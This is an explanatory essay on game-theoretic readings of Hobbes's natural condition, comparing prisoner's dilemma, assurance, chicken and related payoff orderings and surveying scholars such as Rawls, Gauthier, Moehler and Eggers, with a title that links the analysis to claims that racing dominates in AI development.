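# Hobbes's Natural Condition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Claim That Racing Is the Dominant Strategy in AI

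## Hobbes's natural condition and the games used to model it

The natural condition, or state of nature, is Thomas Hobbes's name for human life without a government strong enough to keep order. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that this condition leads to a war of every man against every man, and that the way out is a common power, an authority strong enough to enforce peace and agreements. Since the 1960s, philosophers have restated his argument using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn 2021) recounts that John Rawls and David Gauthier both took the natural condition to be a prisoner's dilemma. People now use the same table of payoffs to explain why companies that build artificial intelligence do not slow down. Both uses depend on a ranking of four outcomes that is hard to establish.

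### What Hobbes argued in chapter 13

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and quickness, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same threat. He finds even less difference in mental ability, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. He adds, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign that the shares are equal.

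Hobbes argues that people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. In his example, a man who plants and builds on good land can expect others to join forces and take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. Whoever takes the land then faces the same danger from others.

Hobbes argues that this danger leads to general war through what he calls anticipation. People who distrust one another (his word for the distrust is "diffidence") cannot make themselves safe by waiting. He writes that there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a threat. He adds that some people take pleasure in conquest and carry it further than their safety requires.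 Others would be glad to live "at ease within modest bounds", but they could not hold out for long by defence alone, so they too must invade to increase their power. Hobbes names three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes men invade for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation.

The war that results need not involve much fighting. Hobbes defines war as a "known disposition" to fight, which lasts for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This disposition is enough to stop people from farming, building, sailing or studying, because the fruit of their work is so uncertain, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

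Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in the natural condition at once. He pointed instead to the reader's own habits, such as locking doors at night and chests inside the house, even in a country with laws and armed officers. His other examples were parts of America, which in his view had no government beyond small families, and the way people live after a civil war has destroyed their government. His last example was kings, who have no power above them. He compared them to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another, because they keep forts and garrisons on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But their subjects go on working behind those frontiers, so this state of war does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

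All these people lack a common power "to keep them all in awe". Without it, Hobbes says, there is no law, hence no injustice, and no property beyond what each can hold on to. Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life do incline people to peace, and reason suggests terms on which they might agree. In chapter 14, he says a man should lay down his right to everything when others do so too, but has no duty to do so alone, because that would "expose himself to prey".

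### Four outcomes and their payoffs

The simplest game that can represent any part of Hobbes's natural condition has two players with two choices each. Two neighbours with no government over them each decide whether to attack or hold back, without knowing what the other has decided. Each neighbour has four possible outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual letters for their payoffs. T (temptation) is the payoff for attacking a neighbour who holds back, R (reward) is the payoff when both hold back, P (punishment) is the payoff when both attack, and S (sucker) is the payoff for holding back when the other attacks.

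Let T be 4, R be 3, P be 2 and S be 0. Each cell of the matrix lists the first neighbour's payoff first.

| | Second neighbour holds back | Second neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First neighbour attacks** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the same numbers for the story that gave the game its name. Police hold two robbers and offer each a deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free (a payoff of 4) and the other serves ten years (0). If both stay silent, they serve two years each (3), and if both confess, they serve five years each (2). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences to make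 the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow.

If the second neighbour holds back, the first gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the second attacks, the first gets 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is therefore the first neighbour's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The second neighbour faces the same payoffs, so attacking is dominant for them too. Both attack and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

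A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium of this game, even though both neighbours would prefer mutual restraint. If both attack, a neighbour who stops alone falls from 2 to 0. If both hold back, either can move from 3 to 4 by attacking. If only one attacks, the other can move from 0 to 2 by attacking too.

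Promises do not change the result. A neighbour does better by attacking whether or not he believes the other's promise of peace. With nobody to enforce it, the promise is what game theorists call cheap talk. The result is also the same if one neighbour moves first in full view of the other. By attacking, the second gets 4 rather than 3 if the first held back, and 2 rather than 0 if the first attacked, so he attacks either way. The first can foresee this, so he expects 0 from holding back and 2 from attacking, and he attacks too.

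Anyone who says that attacking dominates is therefore claiming both that attacking beats holding back when the other side holds back (T > R) and that it does so when the other side attacks (P > S). These claims need different evidence, because T > R depends on what a player could gain from a peaceful neighbour, and P > S depends on what a player under attack would lose by failing to fight. Anyone who says that racing dominates in AI is making the same two claims, with "race" in place of attacking and "restraint" in place of holding back.

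The outcome is regrettable only if R also exceeds P (the third condition), meaning that each player would be better off if both held back than if both attacked. Hobbes's list of what war destroys leaves little doubt that this is true for individuals, though his remark about kings and their subjects suggests that the gap between R and P is smaller for states. When all three conditions hold, the ranking is T > R > P > S and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

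### Five games from three comparisons

Each condition compares two adjacent payoffs in the chain T > R > P > S. Reversing only one comparison produces a different game with different recommended strategies for the players. The table below uses the same four numbers as before in a different order.

| T > R? | P > S? | R > P? | Game | T, R, P, S | Best choice | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
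| Yes | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 2, 0 | Attack, whatever the other does | Both attack |
| Yes | Yes | No | Deadlock | 4, 2, 3, 0 | Attack, whatever the other does | Both attack |
| Yes | No | Yes | Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 2 | The opposite of what the other does | One attacks and the other holds back |
| No | Yes | Yes | Assurance game (stag hunt) | 3, 4, 2, 0 | The same as the other does | Both hold back, or both attack |
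| No | No | Yes | Harmony | 3, 4, 0, 2 | Hold back, whatever the other does | Both hold back |

(Chicken and the assurance game each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random with fixed odds.)

In deadlock both neighbours attack, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, but they would reject a peace treaty because each prefers mutual war to mutual peace. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. For Hobbes's neighbours, this would mean that submitting to an attack is bad but mutual war is worse. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, a 2025 paper that lists these payoff orderings, calls chicken "snowdrift".

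The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in ranking R above T. Its other name, stag hunt, comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. A hunter who is sure of his partner has no reason to leave for the hare. In this game, peace and war are both equilibria. Two neighbours who trust each other can keep the peace without anyone to enforce it, but they will fight if they expect war.

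In these games, a common power changes the payoffs. Suppose an authority in the prisoner's dilemma takes 1.5 from any neighbour who attacks. T falls from 4 to 2.5 and P from 2 to 0.5, while R stays at 3 and S at 0. The result is an assurance game, in which peace is possible but still depends on trust. If the penalty is 3 instead, T becomes 1 and P becomes −1. Holding back is then better whatever the other neighbour does, so peace no longer depends on trust.

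The table omits some games. Four payoffs without ties can be ranked in twenty-four orders, which make twelve different games if one ignores how the two choices are labelled. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) also counts twelve symmetric games, among 78 two-by-two games with strict rankings. The table includes only the five in which a player always prefers the other to hold back (R > S and T > P). *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation* (2013) adopts that restriction so that the word "cooperation" keeps its meaning. Without it, the table would also include games such as Leader, which *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* describes with the order T > S > R > P. A player in Leader would rather hold back and be attacked than live in peace, which is hard to believe of anyone in Hobbes's natural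 condition.

A more serious limit is that the table gives both players the same ranking. Schaefer and Sohn criticize older models of Hobbes for this and for leaving out uncertainty about the other player. Players with different rankings can end up attacking each other under weaker assumptions. Suppose attacking dominates for one neighbour, while the other would rather fight back than be attacked without fighting (P > S) but would keep the peace with a peaceful neighbour. If the second neighbour knows the first's ranking and knows that the first acts on it, he expects an attack and attacks too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma because the result depends on the second player knowing these things about the first. In the ordinary version, each player needs to know only his own payoffs.

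Hobbes also described a war of every man against every man, whereas the matrix has only two players. With many players, whether attacking is better than holding back can depend on how many others hold back. If attacking is better however many do, the game resembles the prisoner's dilemma. If holding back is better only when most others do it, the game is a large stag hunt, and if it is better only when few others do, a large game of chicken. The two-player payoffs do not always determine the equilibria of the larger game. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023) analyzes three-player versions and shows that even harmony can gain equilibria in which two of the three defect, depending on the payoffs from mixed groups. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to the harm that a lone defector can do in a large group. In his leading example, disarmament in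 Hobbes's state of nature, one person who keeps his weapons after everyone else has given theirs up can leave the others worse off than they were in the general war.

### Order, size and what the numbers stand for

Dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory gives the example of three outcomes numbered 3, 2 and 1, which have the same ranking if they are numbered 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Attacking would therefore still dominate in the neighbours' prisoner's dilemma if S were minus a million.

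Sizes begin to matter when a player is unsure what the other will do and no choice is best in every case. Let q be the probability that the other neighbour holds back, and suppose that a player's own choice has no effect on it. The average gain from attacking instead of holding back is then

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

Attacking dominates when both brackets are positive, because the sum is then positive for every q and a player can ignore the odds. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the sum is 2 − q, which never falls below 1. If one bracket is negative, whether attacking is better depends on q and on the size of each bracket.

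In the table's assurance game, T is 3, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0. If the other neighbour holds back with probability q, the gain from attacking is 2 − 3q, so holding back is better only when q is above two thirds. At even odds a player should attack, despite preferring peace to every other outcome. If attacks on an unprepared neighbour become deadlier and S falls from 0 to −10, the payoffs keep the same order and the game is still an assurance game, but the threshold for holding back rises to twelve thirteenths, or about 92 per cent. People who agree on the ranking, and that the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, can therefore still disagree about what to do if they differ over how bad S is or how far to trust the other side.

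Numbers used this way must measure how strongly a player prefers each outcome, as well as the order of preference. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a way to measure this strength by the gambles a person would accept. In the assurance game, giving T a value of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 means that the player would be indifferent between getting T for certain and taking a gamble with a three-in-four chance of R and a one-in-four chance of S.

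A payoff stands for everything the player cares about, which may include money, safety, pride, or the welfare of strangers. The encyclopedia's example involves two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogota. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Each saint has reason to name her own city whatever the other does, so together they secure the smallest donation. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither is selfish. Prisoners who would rather serve extra years than live with the shame of betraying a partner are not in one. Prison terms alone therefore do not determine which game the players are in, and neither would a list of profits.

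According to the encyclopedia, the payoffs in any application should therefore rest on sound empirical evidence. Conduct is one source of such evidence, and many economists even define a player's payoffs by what the player consistently chooses. But two neighbours attacking each other is weak evidence about which game they are in. Mutual attack is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the assurance game, so it counts at most against chicken and harmony. A neighbour who attacks because he expects an attack has shown that he ranks P above S, but he has not faced a choice that would show how he ranks T against R.

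## The natural condition as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The reading of Hobbes's natural condition as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma goes back to Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Moehler's *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) cites all three as examples but rejects the reading. Mintoff's *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation* calls it "a common interpretation" and assumes it for the sake of illustration.

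In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives the example of taxes that fund an army. The army protects every citizen equally, including those who paid nothing towards it, so each citizen is tempted not to pay. Rawls calls this an isolation problem, a term he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. In such a problem, people decide separately, and each decision is rational given what the others do, but the result is worse for everyone than some other course would have been. Rawls says that this is the general case of the prisoner's dilemma, and that Hobbes's state of nature is its "classical example".

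In a footnote, Rawls gives the prisoners one year each if neither confesses and five each if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Rawls writes that each has a sufficient motive to confess, "to protect himself, if not to try to further his own interests". Confessing protects a prisoner who fears that his partner will confess, because it would save him five years (P > S). If his partner stays silent, confessing furthers his own interests by saving him one year (T > R). Hobbes's men have both motives, since they invade for safety and for gain.

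Gauthier compared the natural condition to international disarmament, as Schaefer and Sohn report. Two states might both be better off without their weapons, yet each has a reason to keep them: it could dictate terms if its rival disarmed, and would be at its rival's mercy if it disarmed alone. The comparison suits Hobbes, who used the kings of his own day as an example of the natural condition. But Gauthier later changed his mind, and Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, quotes him writing in 1988 that Hobbes's natural condition "is not a true prisoner's dilemma" and only looks like one, because people's passions wreck agreements that would otherwise be rational.

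### What the text supports

Anyone who defends the reading has to find all three conditions in *Leviathan* and show that they are true of both players. Hobbes's claim that people are roughly equal helps, because it means that either neighbour could be the conqueror or the victim. But people who are equally able to seize a farm may not be equally keen to do it, so two neighbours who face the same four possible outcomes may rank them differently.

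The evidence for R > P is Hobbes's list of what people lose in war, from farming and trade to their lives. He also says that fear of death and hope of comfort incline men to peace, and his fundamental law of nature is to seek it. Piirimäe takes this to establish that R > P. However, Hobbes's list describes what people lose when they have no assurance of peace, so the comparison is between the natural condition and life under a government. R is worse than life under a government, because it is the payoff to two neighbours who have no government and happen not to attack each other. By Hobbes's definition they may still be at war, since neither has any assurance that the peace will last. They are presumably better off than if they were fighting, but by less than the contrast between war and civil life suggests.

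Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose two of Hobbes's people want the same food, both will starve without it, and there is only enough for one. If both hold back, both starve. Eggers argues that encounters like this are zero-sum games, in which one person's gain is the other's loss and mutual cooperation is impossible. Hobbes's argument requires only some encounters to be like this, perhaps in particular places or bad years, for people to become afraid of one another. If Eggers is right, the prisoner's dilemma can at most describe what people do once they are afraid, not the contests over food that made them afraid.

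The case for P > S is stronger. In chapter 13, Hobbes says that people who only defended themselves could not survive for long. In chapter 15, he says that a man who was modest and kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". This is almost exactly the outcome with payoff S.

The political theorist Gabriella Slomp nevertheless denies P > S. She argues that Hobbesian people think violent death so much worse than anything else that they would rather submit than fight, which would make the game chicken. Piirimäe replies that Hobbes recommends anticipation as the way to avoid being mastered by others. Submission is also dangerous, because a master may put his servant in more danger than the servant would choose, and some conquerors may kill for pleasure. Hobbes also says that "most men choose rather to hazard their life,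 than not to be revenged".

Piirimäe is more convincing here, mainly because Slomp sets S too high. The farmer in chapter 13 who is invaded may lose his life as well as his liberty, so holding back does not reliably keep him alive. Hobbes did concede, as Eggers notes, that most states began by conquest, which suggests that many people submit rather than fight to the death. But submitting after losing a war does not show that they would have preferred to be attacked without fighting.

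T > R is the hardest condition to find in the text. The obvious evidence is invasion for gain, in which men seize the crop of a farmer who was not attacking them. This shows that Hobbes thought some people would attack a peaceful neighbour and that everyone else had to take them into account, but it doesn't show that the farmer would do the same. Hobbes adds that the invader then faces the same danger from others, which makes T lower than the value of the crop suggests.

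A better argument for T > R relies on safety. In chapter 11, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He says people need more power to secure what they already have, since power is only useful if it exceeds that of their rivals. A neighbour who holds back this year may attack next year, and conquering him now removes the danger. Hobbes's advice "to master the persons of all men he can" includes people who have shown no hostility. On this argument, even someone who wants only safety might rank T above R.

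But the argument works only if mutual restraint leaves both neighbours in danger. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so R has to include the fear of a later attack. The more dangerous the truce, the lower R is, which makes T > R more plausible and R > P less so. Both can be true, because a truce may be worse than victory and still better than a fight. But Hobbes doesn't say how dangerous he thinks such a truce would be, so the text doesn't establish that R falls between T and P.

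Piirimäe finds another source of T > R in glory. He borrows a model from the political theorist Michael Taylor, in which people care partly about their own payoff and partly about how far it exceeds the other person's. Let α be the weight that a person puts on this difference. Someone who gets x while his neighbour gets y then values the outcome at

α(x − y) + (1 − α)x = x − αy.

Piirimäe starts with an assurance game in which T is 3, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 1. He sets α at 0.5, so half of the neighbour's payoff is subtracted from a person's own. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is then worth 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, while mutual restraint is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. P becomes 1 and S becomes −0.5, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking becomes better than mutual restraint because conquest puts a person above his neighbour instead of level with him. With these starting payoffs, T exceeds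 R whenever α is greater than one third.

Hobbes gives neither the payoffs nor the weight, so the calculation shows only that glory could produce a prisoner's dilemma. Eggers reads the passage on glory differently. Hobbes says that every man wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and that he will hurt those who show contempt for him. This is a reaction to an insult, and a neighbour who stays peacefully at home hasn't insulted anyone. Piirimäe himself describes most people's desire for glory as defensive, which is hard to reconcile with a formula in which everyone benefits from a neighbour's loss.

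*Leviathan* therefore supports P > S well and R > P reasonably well. It supports T > R for some people. For the others, who would be content "within modest bounds", T > R depends on how dangerous peace would be or how much they care about standing above their neighbours. The weaker support for T > R is the main reason critics have proposed an assurance game instead.

### Why the reading attracted philosophers

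Hobbes has to explain the war without making people too aggressive or too foolish because, as Piirimäe points out, the same people must be rational enough to see that they should set up a sovereign and obey him. People who simply loved war would have no reason to want a sovereign, and people too irrational to follow their own interests could not be expected to obey one. Yet if people were reasonable and could keep the peace without a sovereign, they would be living in something like the mild state of nature that John Locke later described, and Hobbes's case for absolute rule would fail.

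A prisoner's dilemma avoids these problems. Each person reasons correctly from his own preferences, and the result is bad for all of them. Rawls thought that the same structure could justify government even among just people, because many people deciding separately will not produce the general good. He called it "a superficial view" that political rule exists only because people are selfish and unjust. Michael Taylor, in the introduction to *The Possibility of Cooperation*, describes *Leviathan* as the first full statement of the argument that people need a state to provide public goods, beginning with domestic peace. Taylor's book criticizes that argument.

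Whether the reading avoids assuming that people are wicked depends on why T exceeds R. If the reason is safety, frightened people who wish no one harm could end up at war. If the reason is gain, everyone in the natural condition is willing to rob a neighbour who poses no threat, and war among such people is unsurprising, even though their reasoning may be faultless.

The reading also explains Hobbes's remark that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Promises don't change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but a common power can. Rawls notes that the prisoners could also escape the dilemma if both were utilitarians and knew this about each other. Each would then consider the total of both sentences, which in Rawls's example is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so neither would have a reason to confess.

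Rawls, though, has the sovereign solve what he calls the assurance problem rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance problem, people are willing to do their part as long as others do theirs, so even a general belief that the sovereign is effective may be enough to make them cooperate. That belief would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player attacks his neighbour even when he is certain that the neighbour will hold back. Rawls thus uses the dilemma to explain why people need a binding agreement, but he assumes people with different preferences when he explains why the agreement needs enforcement.

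### Attacking a neighbour and breaking an agreement

Commentators have used the same matrix for the choice between attacking and holding back and for the choice between breaking and keeping an agreement. *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), a set of course notes from Pomona College, prints two matrices side by side, one for the choice to "anticipate" or "wait" and one for the choice to "break" or "keep" a non-aggression pact. Both rank the outcomes in the same way. This is reasonable for a non-aggression pact, because breaking the pact means attacking and keeping it means waiting, so the promise adds nothing to the original choice.

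Most agreements aren't about attacking. Suppose two farmers agree to help with each other's harvests, one in July and the other in September. Hobbes would call this a covenant, a contract in which at least one party performs later. The same four letters now stand for different payoffs.

| Payoff | Attacking or holding back | Breaking or keeping a promise of help |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | Conquer a neighbour who was not attacking | Receive help and give none |
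| **R** | Both stay at home | Each helps the other |
| **P** | Both attack | Neither helps, and each harvests alone |
| **S** | Be attacked while holding back | Give help and receive none |

The two choices could still have the same ranking of outcomes, but each ranking would need its own evidence. A farmer who gives help and gets none has wasted some work, whereas a man attacked by his neighbour may die. The farmers also act in turn, so by September the one who owes help knows whether the other has performed, while the two neighbours each decide without knowing what the other will do. The farmer who must go first can refuse without breaking the covenant if he has good reason to think that the other will cheat, because Hobbes says that the covenant is then void.

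In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that covenants are "but empty words" unless people perform them, and he answers a "Foole" who thinks it rational to break a covenant whenever breaking it pays. Hobbes replies that it is rational to perform once the other party has done so, which amounts to denying T > R for the farmer who owes help in September. His reply is little evidence of whether he would also deny it for a man deciding whether to attack a peaceful neighbour, since that man may have promised nothing.

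The evidence for P > S, by contrast, is Hobbes's remarks about becoming a prey to others, which come from chapters 14 and 15, where he discusses giving up rights and keeping promises. Piirimäe cites Barry's *Political Argument* for a point from the same chapters, that Hobbes's laws of nature bind people to act only when others obey them too. Combining Hobbes's remarks with the invasions for gain in chapter 13 produces a complete prisoner's dilemma, but its conditions then come from two different choices.

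*The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* locates the dilemma in the agreement to set up a sovereign, and asks whether Hobbesian men would ever keep an agreement to obey. The sovereign is supposed to enforce promises, but his own power seems to rest on one. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019) calls it strange that Hobbes says so little about how words turn into actual force. Alican, in *Fool Me Once, Shame on You, Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, disputes that the social contract contains a prisoner's dilemma at all.

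Eggers thinks that commentators have spent too much time on both kinds of agreement. Hobbes's aim, he argues, was to persuade people who already had a government to obey it, by showing them what life would be like without one. This argument would still work if people could never leave the natural condition, and in *De Cive*, an earlier book, Hobbes calls the war perpetual by its own nature. Eggers adds that in chapter 13 Hobbes derives the war from competition and anticipation, without relying on broken covenants. If so, the claim that attacking dominates has to rest on what Hobbes says about violence, where the support for T > R is weakest.

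### Whether game theory suits Hobbes

Some scholars object to applying game theory to Hobbes at all. One objection is that Hobbes's people have moral duties, which a table of preferences leaves out. Eggers agrees that unconditional duties would be a problem for a game-theoretic reading, but he says that only a minority of scholars find such duties in Hobbes. Another objection is that Hobbes's people act on passion, whereas players in a game are rational. Eggers replies that rationality in game theory means only choosing consistently and effectively in pursuit of what one wants. A man full of hatred can be rational in this sense if he is good at hurting the people he hates. Schaefer and Sohn add that the method resembles Hobbes's own, since he admired geometry and wanted to deduce his conclusions from claims about individuals.

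Piirimäe also defends the method, because he thinks Hobbes saw people as pursuing their own ends rationally, but he criticizes how others have used it. Gregory Kavka openly called his account a "Hobbesian theory" rather than Hobbes's own. Jean Hampton set out to reconstruct Hobbes's theory, decided it needed fixing, and ended up discussing what Hobbes "meant to say". Piirimäe thinks commentators have also taken from modern economics the assumption that everyone wants much the same things. A seventeenth-century writer would more naturally have supposed nobles and commoners had different desires.

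This last complaint is a stronger objection to the standard matrix than to game theory, since a game can give its two players different rankings of the outcomes. Hobbes's distinction between modest people and those who enjoy conquest seems to require such a game.

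## Whether Hobbes's argument needs attack to be dominant

In chapter 13, Hobbes describes people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". Such a person would presumably leave a neighbour alone if the neighbour were certain to do the same. He gets more from mutual restraint (R) than from attacking a neighbour who holds back (T), so attacking is not his dominant strategy. Concern for his safety or pride might still raise T above R, but Hobbes never says that it does. Schaefer and Sohn take modest people to be the majority in the natural condition.

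In the prisoner's dilemma, fear is also unnecessary to explain an attack, because a player attacks even a neighbour he trusts completely. Yet Hobbes says that people anticipate because of their "diffidence of one another". Defenders of the prisoner's dilemma can answer that R already includes the fear of a later attack. But then the matrix takes people's fear as given, while Hobbes was trying to explain how fear leads to war among people who would rather have peace.

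The order of chapter 13 supports the objection. Hobbes goes from equality to competition, then to diffidence, and then to anticipation, which he calls "no more than his own conservation requireth". He mentions people who enjoy conquest only after this, and introduces them with "Also". Eggers concludes, as do Schaefer and Sohn, that these people are an extra reason to attack, and that modest people would have had to attack even without them. Eggers admits that the Latin edition of 1668 is harder to read this way, because Hobbes replaced "Also" with a word meaning "since", as if people who enjoy conquest were the only reason to attack. Eggers prefers the English text because the Latin one still says, a little earlier, that self-preservation makes people fight over things they cannot both have.

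### Moehler's assurance game

If modest people prefer mutual restraint to conquest, two of them who meet are in an assurance game. Moehler argues that this game is the best model of the natural condition as a whole. His main evidence is that Hobbes separates the second law of nature, which requires a man to give up his right to everything when others do so too, from the third, which requires people to keep their covenants.

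According to Schaefer and Sohn, Moehler thinks the two laws deal with different problems. One is a problem of assurance, because everyone in the natural condition wants to leave it and is willing to give up rights to do so, but nobody can be sure that the others will do the same. The other is whether people then keep their agreements, a problem of compliance that Moehler says "arises only after society is established". He also relies on Hobbes's view that a man must perform his part of a covenant once the other party has performed. This fits an assurance game, in which the player who moves second does best to cooperate if the first has cooperated.

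Moehler leaves it to the sovereign to deal with Hobbes's Foole, who would break a covenant whenever he stood to gain. In Moehler's example, the Foole's payoff is 6 if he cheats undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. If he thinks the chance of being caught is three in eight, his expected payoff from cheating is 5/8 × 6 − 3/8 × 2 = 3. This is less than the 4 he would get from mutual cooperation, so the threat of punishment has turned his prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

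The argument from the two laws is weak. Schaefer and Sohn reply that both laws could address problems in the natural condition, which may contain more than one obstacle to cooperation. Hobbes's rule that reasonable suspicion voids a covenant supports them, since he would hardly have needed it if worries about compliance arose only after society began. Moehler also has to place foolish and aggressive people in what he calls the "extended state of nature", whereas Hobbes's chapter 13 places them among modest people, whom they help to frighten.

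Schaefer and Sohn's most damaging objection is that an assurance game has a peaceful equilibrium. Hobbes claimed to deduce war from the absence of a common power, but two people in an assurance game may live in peace permanently. They could reach that equilibrium quite easily if one acted first and the other could see what he did. For example, R could be 4, T 3, P 2 and S 0. If the first person holds back, the second gets 4 by holding back and 3 by attacking, so he holds back too. The first can foresee this and has no reason to attack. Talking also seems to help, since Schaefer and Sohn cite experiments on assurance games in which communication made the better equilibrium overwhelmingly likely. An assurance game therefore explains how modest people could end up at war, but gives no reason to think that war is inevitable.

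### When a modest person attacks

These payoffs are those of the running prisoner's dilemma with T and R swapped. A modest person who cannot see the other's choice should therefore attack once the chance of being attacked exceeds one third. At a 30 per cent chance, holding back has an expected payoff of 2.8 and attacking 2.7, so he holds back. At 40 per cent, holding back has an expected payoff of 2.4 and attacking 2.6, so he attacks, although he would still prefer peace to any other outcome.

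Moehler uses different payoffs (4 for R, 3 for T, 0 for P and −2 for S) but gets the same threshold, because it depends on only two differences. A modest person who attacks a peaceful neighbour loses R − T, which is 1 in both examples. If he holds back and his neighbour attacks, he loses P − S, which is 2 in both. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two losses.

Suppose that a fifth of all neighbours are dominating people who always attack, and that nobody can tell them apart from the rest. If every modest person holds back, the chance that a neighbour attacks is one in five, so holding back is the right choice. But if a modest person expects more than one in six of the other modest people to attack out of fear, his total risk rises above one third and he should attack too. Both peace among the modest and general war are therefore equilibria. Once dominating people make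 up more than a third of the population, a modest person should attack whatever the other modest people do, and war is the only equilibrium.

Acting in turn makes peace easier but does not guarantee it. If a modest person moves first and holds back, he gets 4 from a modest neighbour and 0 from a dominating one. If he attacks, either kind of neighbour fights back and he gets 2. He should therefore hold back as long as fewer than half of his neighbours are dominating, compared with at most a third when both choose at once.

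Eggers thinks that modest people would attack without working out the odds. He suggests that they follow a maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of attacking is 2 and the worst result of holding back is 0, so the rule favours attack. It would do so even if the chance of being attacked were one in a million, and it is doubtful that anyone who longs for peace would live by such a rule. Attacking is also less safe than this reasoning implies. Gregory Kavka, whose objection Moehler reports, pointed out that an attacker exposes himself to his victims' defences and marks himself as someone others should eliminate first. Eggers concedes that whether a modest person is right to attack depends on probabilities and payoffs that Hobbes does not supply.

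### Models in which people doubt one another

Two models include Hobbes's modest people but mix them with dominating people whom they cannot recognize. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, criticizes earlier work for assuming that everyone in anarchy has the same preferences. His "moderates" rank mutual cooperation first, and his "dominators" rank exploiting others first. People of the same kind can differ in how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, so one moderate may attack after much less provocation than another.

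Schaefer and Sohn describe his computer simulation. The players start with randomly varied preferences, meet without knowing whom they are facing, and change strategy as they learn from experience which choice works better. If even a tiny proportion of the population are dominators, the moderates tend to end up attacking too. For a wide range of settings, war does not break out without dominators, unless moderates often attack by accident, which can start a war among them.

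Schaefer and Sohn object that a simulation is not a deduction of the kind Hobbes wanted to give. This matters much more for deciding what Hobbes's argument was than for deciding whether people without a government would fight. On the second question, Vanderschraaf's players are in one respect more believable than Hobbes's, because they learn from experience and do not have to be perfectly rational.

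Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, also argues that Hobbes's primary cause of conflict is uncertainty rather than egoism. His model is a Bayesian game with only two kinds of player, modest and dominating. Players do not know each other's preferences, but they can judge how likely each kind of player is. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung shows that war is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominating people or if people value their own lives highly enough.

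The more a modest person values his life, the lower S is, so he should attack at a lower risk of being attacked. If S is −97 instead of 0, he should attack when that risk is greater than one in a hundred, so far fewer dominating people are needed to start a war.

Chung calls a pre-emptive attack "the dominant strategy for everybody", but this does not make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, once more than a third of the population always attacks, attacking is better for a modest person whatever other modest people do. He attacks because he cannot tell whether his neighbour is peaceful. If he knew that the neighbour was peaceful, he would hold back, so his R still exceeds his T.

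Schaefer and Sohn doubt that Hobbes's people value life as highly as Chung's second case requires. For an arbitrarily small number of dominating people to produce war, everyone else must value life arbitrarily highly, and Hobbes says elsewhere that a life of great pain can make people count death as a good. They add that a person who valued his life so highly would never take the slightest risk to help anyone, which is a strange result for a model meant to avoid egoism. These objections show that the model cannot make war certain everywhere. But Hobbes only needs modest people to fear death enough to attack given the number of dominating people they actually live among. If they would attack whenever more than one in a hundred of their neighbours were dominating, they will attack when two in a hundred are.

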